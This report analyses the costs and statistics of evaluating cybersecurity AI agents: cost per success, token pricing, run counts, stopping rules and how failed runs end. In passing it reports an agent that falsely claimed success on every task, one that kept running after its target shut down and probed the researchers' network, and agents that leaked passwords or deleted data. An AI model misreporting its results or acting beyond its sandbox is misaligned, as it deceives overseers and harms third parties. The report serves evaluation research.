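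Saving money on each run can raise the cost of a success. Bouzenia and colleagues designed an agent that ends with a separate model call to check the evidence that the analysis worked. Removing this check lowered the cost per task from $0.34 to $0.31, but the verified success rate fell from 89% to 69%, so the cost per success rose from $0.38 to $0.45. Bouzenia and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference is approximate.

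A calculation of cost per success must count only real successes. One agent claimed success on every task when it used DeepSeek-V3.2, but manual checks confirmed only 57%. Relying on its claims would have understated the cost per success by more than 40%.

The estimated cost per success is also very imprecise when there are few successes. With one success in 24 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 per run, that gives a range of about $190 to $38,000 per success.

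When no run succeeds, the formula has no value, but the money spent still gives a lower bound on the cost per success. If n runs all fail, and n is at least about 30, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. The cost per success is then at least a third of the total spent. An evaluator who has spent $10,000 without a success can rule out a cost per success below about $3,300. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to state how much they spent on an unsolved task before they stopped, including spending on tools and human help.

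### Attack and defence under the same dollar cap

Kassianik and colleagues put dollar caps on two public benchmarks, Cybench for attack and the BOTS v1 log investigation for defence. Their paper does not name an employer for any of the three authors, so it does not show whether they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

They used the same agent loop for both benchmarks and changed only the tools. Each model attempted each task three times, usually with a cap of $2.10 per run. They recorded spending on the model separately from spending on tools. On Cybench, the only tools were a command line and Python, which they counted as free. On BOTS v1, they counted log searches as free but charged $0.005 for a web search, $0.0258 for a preview of a domain's ownership history and $1.29 for the full history, which is more than half the usual cap.

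GPT-5.5 had the best result on Cybench, solving 94.1% of tasks at a published cost of $1.16 per solved task. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result on BOTS v1, earning 93.9% of the points at $2.98 per 1,000 points.

The $1.16 is about three times the cost per success as defined above, because Kassianik and colleagues divided the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the number of challenges solved in an average round. This is clear from Opus 4.8's Cybench runs, which cost $94.58 in total. If that paid for a single round of 39 tasks, the average run would have cost $2.43, which is more than the cap. The last column below gives the total cost divided by the number of successful runs.

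| Model and cap | Success rate | Total cost | Published cost per solved challenge | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, $2.10 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, $2.10 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.10 | 9.4% | $1.55 | $0.42 | $0.14 |

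The correction doesn't change the order of the models. The BOTS v1 costs probably need the same correction, which would put Opus 4.8 at about $0.99 per 1,000 points.

The two rows for DeepSeek v4 Flash come from the same runs, with the lower cap applied afterwards. They show the same pattern as the ten-run example, but in real data. The lower cap reduces the cost per success, but the higher cap yields 12 more successes for another $18.45, or $1.54 each.

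GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success in the table because it refused the task in most of its runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing. The model solved 87.2% of the tasks in a later set of runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Cost per success should therefore always appear next to the success rate.

To measure the effect of spending more, Kassianik and colleagues compared each model's full score with its score under a $0.80 cap. The table gives the gain in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

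| Model | Gain on Cybench | Gain on BOTS v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |

The researchers conclude that attack benefits from more spending in a way that defence does not. Their explanation is that extra money on a capture-the-flag task lets the agent explore further, run more commands and recover from false starts. In a log investigation, the agent has often already missed the important field or skipped a check, and the extra money only pays for more searches in the wrong place.

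This explanation is plausible, but the results support it less clearly than the conclusion suggests. GPT-5.5 gained more on the defensive benchmark than on the offensive one. Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on BOTS v1 because it had already earned 91.3% of the points at $0.80.

The researchers also doubled the BOTS v1 cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. However, the runs with the higher cap cost less in total, $39.29 against $43.50, so the agent did not spend the additional money, partly because a separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of the 93 runs at that cap. The test is therefore weak evidence of what greater spending would achieve.

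Some models may also have been trained on the answers, because BOTS v1 has been public since 2017. With only the question text and no tools, Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% and GPT-5.5 54.9%, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 18.4%. Recalling a memorized answer costs little, so the low cost of Opus 4.8 may not carry over to a new incident.

### Cheaper tokens from open-weight models

Models differ far more in price per token than in the number of tokens they use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

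These costs are per run, not per success, because none of the four models finished the attack. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but those runs are useless if DeepSeek has no chance of finishing.

AISI also compared costs on its shorter tasks, using only those that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. Because none of these runs failed, the cost per run is the same as the cost per success.

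| Pair of models | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

This comparison of price for equal results is fair only on tasks that both models can reliably solve. On harder tasks, a cheaper model may fail often enough to lose its price advantage. The two pairs may also involve different tasks, so the figures do not show that DeepSeek V4-Pro is 22 times cheaper than GLM-5.2. AISI does not specify whether "per task" covers one attempt or all five, so the ratios are more reliable than the dollar amounts. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose prices may differ from the advertised ones.

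### A ceiling of $12,500

Evaluators often publish a token cap but not the amount spent, so some cost estimates multiply the cap by a token price. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, estimated that one attempt at AISI's corporate network with Claude Mythos Preview cost $12,500, and that all ten cost $125,000. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, repeated the figure in April but corrected it in October, showing that it equals the cap of 100 million tokens multiplied by $125 per million, the model's price for output tokens. This calculation prices every token as output, but input tokens cost $25 per million.

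The same 100 million tokens can cost very different amounts, because most of an agent's tokens are input and much of that input can be cached. The lower two rows use illustrative proportions, with cached input at a tenth of the normal price.

| Composition of the 100 million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| All output | $12,500 |
| 99% input and 1% output, without caching | $2,600 |
| 99% input and 1% output, with 90% of the input cached | about $600 |

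AISI's figure of $85 for an Opus run shows how large the difference can be. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Breunig's method would put their runs at $2,500, 29 times AISI's figure. Even if every token had been uncached input, a run would have cost $500, so most of the tokens must have been cached input.

Mythos Preview's prices are five times those of Opus. If its runs had the same mix of tokens, each would have cost about $425, in line with Crosley's estimate of a few hundred dollars. AISI has not published the actual cost. The early version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, so each success would have cost at most about $1,400 by the $425 estimate and almost $42,000 by Breunig's. A small criminal group could afford such an attack at the lower figure but might not be able to at the higher one.

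Multiplying the cap by the output price is still useful for estimating the most a run could cost, but it overstates the cost of runs that succeed early, since they never reach the cap.

### Paying for a safe success

A solved task may be of little use if the agent exposes its operator or damages the target while solving it. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) ran eight models on 14 small simulated web services and asked three judge models to review each transcript. They count a run as a safe success if the agent solves the task and most judges find no lapse, such as leaking a password or deleting other people's data.

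| Model | Cost per run | Cost per solved run | Cost per safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $0.27 | $0.31 | $0.54 |
| Trinity Large | $0.31 | $0.76 | $0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.58 | $0.72 | $1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.71 | $1.12 | $2.05 |

Counting only safe successes raises GLM 5.2's cost per success by about 70%, because many of its solutions were reckless. Trinity Large solved far fewer tasks but usually solved them safely, so its cost rises by only about 20%. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of safe successes, at 53.8%, but each one cost twice as much as GLM 5.2's.

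These averages combine tasks of very different difficulty. No model achieved a safe success on 4 of the 14 tasks, so the figure of $0.54 per safe success does not apply to them. Per-task costs would be more informative, though many would be based on only five to ten runs.

The costs are also estimates, which Dawson and Wood calculated from average token counts. The estimates exclude judging, which added about $0.08 per run. If a company judged every run this way, GLM 5.2 would cost it about $0.70 per safe success. No human experts have validated the judges' verdicts, and any errors would change the number of safe successes and therefore the cost of each one.

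### Costs beyond the tokens

Human labour can cost more than the model. Crosley describes a session in which an Anthropic researcher used GLM-5.3-Flash to turn the public details of a browser fix into a working attack. The model worked for eight hours and cost $20.40. The researcher spent 20 minutes on it, which would cost $33 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. In a test of AISI's own research platform, the tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000, but separating the important findings from the rest required the judgement of the most experienced engineers. Kassianik and colleagues' cost figures exclude the time analysts need to review an agent's answers, as well as the cost of the servers and the log system.

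Costs per success normally leave out money spent on preparation, including preparation that fails. For example, Dawson and Wood first ran GPT-5.6 Sol through an intermediary whose filter kept the model from taking any action in 50 of 70 runs. They then obtained special access from OpenAI and based their cost figures on the new runs. Irregular points out that a skilled attacker may invest in tools that make later runs cheaper, while an unskilled one may pay more because they can't reproduce the evaluators' scaffold.

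For some attackers, detection matters more than money. Cost per success assumes that a failed attempt leaves the attacker free to try again, which is often true for criminals who attack many poorly defended targets. It is less true for a state that wants access to one particular system. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders and ending the campaign. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

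p / [p + d(1 − p)]

With Irregular's 1.7% success rate and a 5% chance of detection per failure, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of succeeding before being detected, however much they could spend. The figure of $224 per success would then be misleading, because most campaigns would end in detection.

An attacker usually knows when an attempt has worked, but an analyst may not notice when an agent's answer about an incident is wrong. Retrying helps the analyst only if someone can tell which answer is correct, and checking may cost more than the runs.

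Prices can also change quickly. Anthropic charges $10 and $50 per million input and output tokens for Claude Mythos 5, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. The same run would cost 60% less on Mythos 5, even if the newer model were no more capable. Irregular recommends publishing token counts alongside dollar amounts so that readers can update the costs. The counts need to list output, uncached input and cached input separately, because a single total would leave the cost as uncertain as it is in Breunig's estimate.

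### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

METR (2026) distinguishes two ways to compare agents. Evaluators can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix a score and compare the spending needed to reach it. The second method works only if every agent can reach the score. It can compare older and newer models on tasks that both can do, as in AISI's comparison of reliably solved tasks, but it cannot show that a new model solves a task its predecessor could not solve at any level of spending. Evaluators can measure spending in tokens, money or time, and the choice can change the ranking.

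Comparing models at equal token counts is most useful for tracking technical progress, because price cuts do not affect the result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming both models had the same price per token. That comparison reflects only token use and leaves out failed runs, so it does not show which model costs less per success at the prices customers pay. Token counts are also an imperfect way to compare models, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

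Comparing models at equal spending is better than comparing them at equal numbers of tool calls for choosing a model to buy or estimating what an attacker with limited funds could do. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash beat Opus 4.8 under the same $2.10 cap. DeepSeek averaged 145 tool calls per run and Opus averaged 24, so a cap on tool calls would have penalized DeepSeek for taking many inexpensive steps.

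The cost of a success can also be compared with the cost of human labour. Crosley cites an AISI result in which GPT-5.5 completed a task for $1.73 that took an expert about 12 hours. At $100 an hour, the expert would cost $1,200, almost 700 times as much. But the $1.73 covers only one successful run, and a fair comparison would include any failed runs. METR adds that the total should ideally include every cost of reaching the score, such as running experiments, as well as the model or the human's time.

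Comparing agents over equal time matters when a delay causes harm, for example while an intruder is still in the network or before a company has installed a patch. The model with the lowest price per token may then be a poor choice. In the tests by Bouzenia and colleagues, GPT-5-nano had the lowest token price but took 144 minutes per task on average, while Gemini-3-Flash took 36. Results under a time limit also depend on the provider's speed and on how many runs the user can start at once. An attacker who can afford 100 simultaneous runs may succeed within an hour, at the same cost per success as one who takes several days to do them one after another.

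## What an evaluation costs to run, and how many runs it needs

Cost per success estimates what someone would pay to use an agent. Evaluators have a different bill, because they need enough runs, successful or not, to estimate how often the agent succeeds:

total cost = build + M · N · r · (c + v)

Here M is the number of models, N the number of tasks and r the number of runs per task. The average run costs c to carry out and v to review. Building the tasks and their environments is a fixed cost, which evaluators can spread over every model they test later.

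Figures from two AISI publications give a rough estimate of what an evaluation costs. McFadyen and colleagues ran each of their 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times, and runs with the same cap cost AISI about $10 on average in the March experiment. At that rate, an evaluation would cost $3,550 for one model (71 × 5 × $10) and $35,500 for ten. This is only an illustration, because the $10 average comes from a different selection of tasks and models. The real figure could be several times higher for an expensive model like Mythos Preview. It also depends on the mix of tasks, since Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on its easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

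Review can cost more than the runs. If a person spends ten minutes on each of 355 transcripts at $100 an hour, the review costs about $5,900. A model can do the same job for much less (Dawson and Wood's judges cost about $0.08 per run), but model review can also be expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey from the EvalEval Coalition, gives the example of PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. One attempt at a paper costs about $400, and grading it costs $66 with a small judge model or about $830 with a larger one.

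Evaluation runs also take time. In AISI's paper on its cyber ranges, the best Opus 4.6 run with 100 million tokens took around 10 hours (cited in Bowley, 2026, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*). Ten such runs in a row would take about four days.

### The same tasks at 33 times the price

The EvalEval survey's main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run. But HAL included only one pass through each combination of model and benchmark, and the survey estimates that eight passes would cost about $320,000.

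The price of a run depends heavily on the agent's configuration, which includes the model, scaffold and token budget. According to the survey, the Exgentic project spent $22,000 comparing agent configurations and found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks. With the same spread, an evaluation that costs $3,550 in the cheapest configuration would cost about $117,000 in the most expensive.

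Agents that cost more to run often scored no higher. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

The survey cites the 33-fold spread as evidence that the choice of scaffold strongly affects cost. That seems right, but the survey's examples don't isolate the scaffold's effect. The two agents on Online Mind2Web used different models as well as different scaffolds, and input token prices alone vary 150-fold among the models the survey lists. HAL's benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service, so the size of the spread on cybersecurity tasks is an open question.

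### What ten runs can show

With few runs, the measured success rate can be far from the true one. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the result. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, a result this bad or worse would occur only 2.5% of the time.

The calculation is simplest when every run succeeds. An agent whose true success rate is p succeeds in 12 of 12 runs with probability p¹². Setting p¹² to 0.025 gives a p of 0.735, so 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate of 74%. Evaluators have reported the first three results below from cyber ranges, and the last is hypothetical.

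| Successes | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 runs may be no better than one that succeeds in 3 of 10. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test.

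Precision is expensive because the width of the confidence interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. An evaluator needs about 100 runs to measure a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points in either direction, and about 385 to measure it to within 5 points. AISI paid $85 for an Opus run on its simulated corporate network. At that price, 100 runs cost $8,500 and 385 runs cost about $32,700.

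### More tasks or more runs per task

These intervals treat each run as an independent draw, which is reasonable for repeated runs on one task. But a hundred runs on one cyber range are weak evidence of how the agent would do on another. The same problem arises when evaluators pool five runs on each of 71 tasks and count them as 355 independent results. If a task requires a technique that the agent doesn't know, all five runs will fail for the same reason.

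Let V_b be the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and V_w the average variance between runs on the same task. The 95% margin of error for the average score on tasks of this kind is then approximately

1.96 · √[(V_b + V_w/r) / N]

Extra runs reduce only the second term. If an agent succeeds in 89% of runs on half of the tasks and 11% on the other half, V_b is about 0.15 and V_w is about 0.10. The table shows the margins at $10 per run.

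| Design | Cost of runs | Margin for tasks of this kind | Margin for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 tasks, 1 run each | $710 | ±11.6 points | ±7.4 points |
| 71 tasks, 5 runs each | $3,550 | ±9.6 points | ±3.3 points |
| 71 tasks, 20 runs each | $14,200 | ±9.2 points | ±1.6 points |
| 355 tasks, 1 run each | $3,550 | ±5.2 points | ±3.3 points |

Running each task more than a few times adds little to an estimate of how good the agent is at capture-the-flag tasks in general. An evaluator who cares only about these 71 tasks, for example to check whether a new scaffold improves the score on them, can leave out V_b, and extra runs then help as much as extra tasks.

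New tasks, however, cost money to build. If building a task costs h and running every model on it once costs c, the best number of runs per model on each task for estimating general ability is about √[(h/c) · (V_w/V_b)]. Assuming a task costs $1,000 to build and each run costs $10, that is about eight runs when testing one model. With ten models, c rises to $100 and the best number drops to about three runs per model. Public tasks cost almost nothing to add, so evaluators should use as many as they can and run each model once on each task.

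Many runs on a single task are worth paying for when an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can do one particular dangerous thing. If the agent's true success rate is 5%, five runs have only a 23% chance of producing at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs, which cost $590 at $10 each.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Most evaluators fix the number of runs in advance, so they keep testing after some results are already clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, an open-source tool from AISI that determines during an evaluation whether more runs are needed. It works with Inspect, AISI's testing software, which can skip tasks or repeated runs based on earlier results.

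The tool tracks a 97% credible interval for each task and for each group of tasks, such as one model's results on one benchmark. Under the statistical model's assumptions, this interval contains the true success rate with 97% probability. For groups, the tool uses a hierarchical model, which pulls the estimate for a task with few runs towards the average of the others. In Pilditch's tests, optstop stopped once the interval was narrower than 5 percentage points. It can also stop if the interval is barely shrinking. If neither happens, the evaluation continues to the planned number of runs.

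A precision rule is risky when successes are rare, because a string of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, which forces more runs.

Pilditch tested the tool in shadow mode, where all planned runs take place and the software only records when it would have stopped. The nine tests covered three kinds of score (pass or fail, ordered grades and continuous scores), and each had about 200 questions and ten repetitions. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. The resulting scores differed from those based on all runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

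This is good evidence for question-answering and writing benchmarks, which made up all nine tests, but the savings are smaller for cybersecurity evaluations. Most of their scores are pass or fail, which give the least information per run. On the pass-or-fail benchmark where the model scored about 50%, optstop would have stopped only after 815 runs. A suite of 71 tasks with five runs each has only 355. With the variances in the example above, the interval would still be about 7 points wide after all 355 runs, so the precision rule would never apply. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that designs with fewer runs save less, but adds that cutting even a few long runs can save a lot of money.

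The group's interval covers the average of the tasks in the evaluation, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the result applies to other tasks. The interval may also be too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

None of the nine tests triggered the safeguard for rare successes, because even the weakest model scored about 5%. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on artificial data with a true success rate of about 0.7%, after raising its threshold from the default 1% to 10%. The tool stopped after 120 runs and estimated a 2.7% success rate without the safeguard, but continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8% with it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities would probably need to raise the threshold too, since the default gives no extra protection at a success rate of 2%.

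Statisticians disagree about how much it matters if an evaluator looks at the results before deciding whether to continue. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, requires a valid sequential stopping rule, because someone who checks an ordinary confidence interval after every run has many chances to stop when the results are misleading. Pilditch argues that Bayesian estimates remain valid regardless of why the evaluator stops. He concedes that this argument doesn't strictly apply to optstop's estimates for single tasks, where the starting assumptions depend on the data.

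AISI suggests that evaluators first apply the tool to a finished evaluation, then run it in shadow mode, and only then let it stop runs. For cybersecurity agents, the first step would cost almost nothing because AISI already has thousands of completed runs.

### Shorter runs and fewer tasks

Optstop reduces the number of runs but not their length. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that shortens individual runs instead. It ends a run when further steps are unlikely to change the outcome, which it predicts from reference answers and records of other agents' runs on the same task. According to Singapore Management University, where one of the researchers works, the method cut steps by 13% to 26% and tokens by up to 44% on three benchmarks, and predicted outcomes with 89% to 97% accuracy.

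The method suits coding agents that developers test repeatedly. It is riskier for measuring the limits of a new model on cybersecurity tasks. Software trained on weaker agents could wrongly predict failure for runs that succeed late, like those in AISI's March experiment. An error rate of 3% to 11% is also as large as many of the success rates that evaluators want to detect.

Evaluators can also drop tasks. According to the EvalEval survey, they can often cut a benchmark of simple questions 100- to 200-fold without changing model rankings. For agents, the best method in the survey keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, which reduces costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. This method preserves rankings but removes the tasks that would reveal a new capability, because no earlier agent could solve them.

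Choosing the best of several agents requires much less testing than measuring each one. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tested successive halving, in which all candidates attempt a few tasks, the weaker half is dropped and the rest continue. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, this met the paper's target for selection quality at 6.55% of the cost of testing everything. Stopping once the expected improvement became small worked less well, reducing spending by 16.1 percentage points of the full budget but lowering the quality score from 0.756 to 0.614. The paper also warns that a rule may stop early because the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the candidates, which can be mistaken for efficiency.

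### Minimum informative budgets

The cost of each run depends on the token cap, so evaluators want to know the lowest cap that still shows what a model can do. AISI calls this the minimum informative budget and is trying to define it by checking whether the share of tasks a model can solve has stopped rising with more tokens.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports a similar exercise for TerminalBench, in which researchers raised the time limit to as much as 32 times the original. At the longest limit, few runs timed out except those of small models, so most remaining failures had other causes. At the original limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in the Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, but most of this gap disappeared when both had more time. The paper recommends setting a justified minimum time limit and then testing how much scores change with the limit, rather than fitting the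 limit to one set of agents.

That advice matters for cybersecurity tasks because a token budget that is enough for one model may be too small for its successor. Even 50 million tokens may have been too few on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Evaluators have to run past the point where a curve flattens to find it, so the method saves money only on later evaluations, and only if the newer model doesn't need more tokens.

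A curve can also flatten for different reasons. On AISI's simulated corporate network, McFadyen and colleagues found that the curves of the oldest and newest of five models had levelled off within 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, seemed unable to get further, while the newest, Mythos Preview, probably levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

### Forecasting from cheap runs

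AISI also suggests estimating results at a large budget from runs at a small one, for example by extending the capability curve. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs by 2.5 million tokens and 26% by 5 million. If each further doubling also adds 6 points, the success rate at 50 million tokens will be about 46%.

But the 6-point gain comes from only 21 successes. Its exact 95% interval is roughly 4 to 9 points, which puts the forecast anywhere from 38% to 56%. The true uncertainty is greater because runs on the same task aren't independent. The forecast also assumes that the curve stays straight on a logarithmic scale. AISI's cybersecurity curves were roughly straight up to 50 million tokens, but *When Agents Slow Down* found diminishing gains on 14 open-ended problems from other fields, where agents had up to 100 million tokens per session.

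Forecasting results for a single task is even harder. If an agent solves a task only after 20 million tokens, its runs at 5 million contain no successes to extrapolate from. Evaluators would have to use other information, such as how long the task takes a human or how the model performs elsewhere. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) relates an agent's progress during long tasks to separate measures of the model's capability, and weighs the expected gain from continuing against the cost.

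In July 2026, AISI described both minimum informative budgets and forecasting as work in progress. Its blog had no follow-up on either by late October, so neither method has a published validation on cybersecurity tasks. A first test of forecasting would need no new runs. Evaluators could take completed runs of 50 million tokens, fit a curve to the successes in the first 5 million, and compare its forecast with the later results. The fairest test would develop the method on older models and apply it to newer ones, because forecasting is meant to replace expensive runs on newer models.

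## Run logs: how attempts end and where the tokens go

Every run leaves a log of the commands the agent issued, the time and tokens each step took, and the reason the run stopped. Evaluators can use a script to find why runs ended, which step they reached, how often the agent repeated a command and, with some interpretation, how many tokens went to each activity, all without reading what the model wrote. This takes little effort and covers every run, while a person may need most of an hour to grade a single transcript.

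### Stop reasons

The common stop reasons differ in whether a larger budget could have changed the result.

| Stop reason | What happened | Could a larger budget alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap reached | The run used up its tokens, money, steps or time | Possibly |
| Context overflow | The history outgrew what the model can read | No, but context compaction might have |
| Gave up | The agent ended the run with budget left | No |
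| Answers used up | The agent's last permitted answer was wrong | No |
| Refusal | The model declined the task | No |
| Suspended | A program hung and the agent never regained control | No |
| Error | A tool, the sandbox or the model's provider failed | No |

Only runs that reach a cap are budget-limited failures. Software can detect most of these endings automatically. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing general-purpose agents, identifies timeouts, step limits and context overflow mainly from runtime signals, but uses a language model to classify failed runs as a whole. It allows several labels per run, so its percentages are shares of labels, not of runs.

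Evaluators also have to make sure that a run stops. During work on *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, a target machine shut down but the agent kept running. It scanned the researchers' local network and began probing other systems before they stopped it.

### 3,024 attempts with a $3 cap

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) mainly compares live competitions with older challenges, but it also counts how 3,024 attempts at 180 NYU CTF Bench tasks ended. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two scaffolds. EnIGMA gives a single agent interactive tools such as a debugger, while D-CIPHER has one model plan and others carry out the commands. Each combination of model and scaffold had up to three attempts per task, with a cap of about $3 per attempt.

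Only 158 attempts succeeded, or 5.2%. The share of tasks solved within three attempts was higher, at 10.6% to 19.4% depending on the combination. The other 2,866 attempts ended in one of three ways:

- Cost limit: spending reached the cap, and the software ended the attempt regardless of what the agent was doing.
- Suspended: the attempt stalled, for example because the agent opened a text editor that never returned control or ran a script that never finished.
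- Gave up: the agent decided that it could not solve the challenge and stopped early.

| Failed attempts | Number | Cost limit | Suspended | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,866 | 45.22% | 30.36% | 24.42% |
| EnIGMA | 1,365 | 58.10% | 21.32% | 20.58% |
| D-CIPHER | 1,501 | 33.51% | 38.57% | 27.92% |
| Qualifying rounds | 1,675 | 46.81% | 30.15% | 23.04% |
| Final rounds | 1,191 | 42.99% | 30.65% | 26.36% |

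The 1,296 attempts that hit the cost limit are budget-limited failures, because nobody knows what the agent would have done with more money. The success rate per attempt would have been between 5.2%, the actual rate, if none of them had eventually succeeded, and 48.1% if all of them had. The log has no information that would narrow this range. In another 700 attempts, the agent gave up with money left, so a higher limit would not have changed its decision unless it took its budget into account.

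Both agents' mistakes and weaknesses in the scaffold contributed to the suspended attempts. On cryptography tasks, agents wrote search scripts with no stopping condition. On tasks that involve attacking a running program, they often waited for output that never came. A scaffold that interrupts slow commands would have let the agent try something else. The same three models ran in both scaffolds, so D-CIPHER's larger share of suspended attempts is probably due to its design.

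Lee and colleagues suggest that agents gave up more often in the final rounds because those tasks are harder and the agents ran out of ideas before using up their budget. This fits the success rates, which were 6.5% of attempts in qualifying rounds and 3.4% in finals. But the give-up rates differ by only 3.3 percentage points, about two standard errors even before allowing for repeated attempts at the same task, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

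How runs end also depends heavily on the model. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer Claude and GPT-5 models in D-CIPHER on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the agent must work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Of 852 failed runs, 50% used up their budget, 25% ended with the agent giving up and 19% reached a cap on planning rounds. Tool errors and timeouts accounted for most of the rest. But GPT-5.3 Codex gave up in 98% of its failed runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of budget in 95% of its failed runs. Raising the budget might therefore help Sonnet but would do almost nothing for Codex.

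Runs that stop for the same reason may involve different amounts of work. GPT-5.4 reached its spending cap after 129 turns and GPT-5 after 177, at a similar total cost.

### Partial credit

When two runs hit the same cap, one agent may have found nothing useful while the other was a single command away from the flag. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* presents DeepRed, a benchmark that measures this difference with partial credit. The researchers used public write-ups to divide each of ten challenges into checkpoints, which are observable results such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold on the target. The agent may use any tool to reach them. Each checkpoint counts as passed or failed, and a run's score is the share it passed. The researchers chose challenges with a single solution path, so the checkpoints follow one sequence.

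To score checkpoints, one language model summarises the log and another uses the summary to decide which checkpoints the agent reached, so a poor summary can leave out evidence the second model needs. To test this method, four people graded 60 runs, with two graders for each run. Their average agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best pair of models reached 0.72 with the human graders. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the judging.

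The researchers tested ten models with three runs per challenge and a cap of 60 steps. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, with a reported range of 29% to 44%. The next best model completed 22% and the weakest 5%. These scores reflect partial progress, and in preliminary tests no agent obtained the final flag on any of the ten challenges. The researchers excluded models that cost more than $10 per million output tokens, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest agents.

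Average completion ranged from 24.6% on the easiest challenge to 10.1% on the hardest. According to the researchers, agents did best when they could break into a website and then gain administrator rights by familiar methods, and struggled when they had to find hidden files, recover disguised information or keep track of findings over many steps. This explanation fits the two hardest challenges but not the next two, HelpDesk (14.8%) and Nexus (15.2%), which both follow the familiar pattern of attacking a website and then gaining greater rights.

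Partial credit can also show whether a cap limited an agent's progress. MiniMax-M1 averaged 59.9 steps, so nearly all its runs must have reached the 60-step cap, and its failures would count as budget-limited if classified by stop reason alone. But the researchers observed that agents generally made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, some repeated failed commands or started over, and others looked for the flag without first gaining the necessary access rights. If MiniMax-M1 followed the same pattern, another 60 steps would probably have added little.

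### When partial credit misleads

DeepRed counts all checkpoints equally, even when some are much harder than others. Suppose a challenge has ten checkpoints, and the first five involve routine scanning of the target. An agent that can only scan would score 50%. If the researchers had combined the scanning into one checkpoint, the same run would have passed one of six and scored 17%. Score differences between DeepRed's challenges may partly reflect how finely the researchers divided them.

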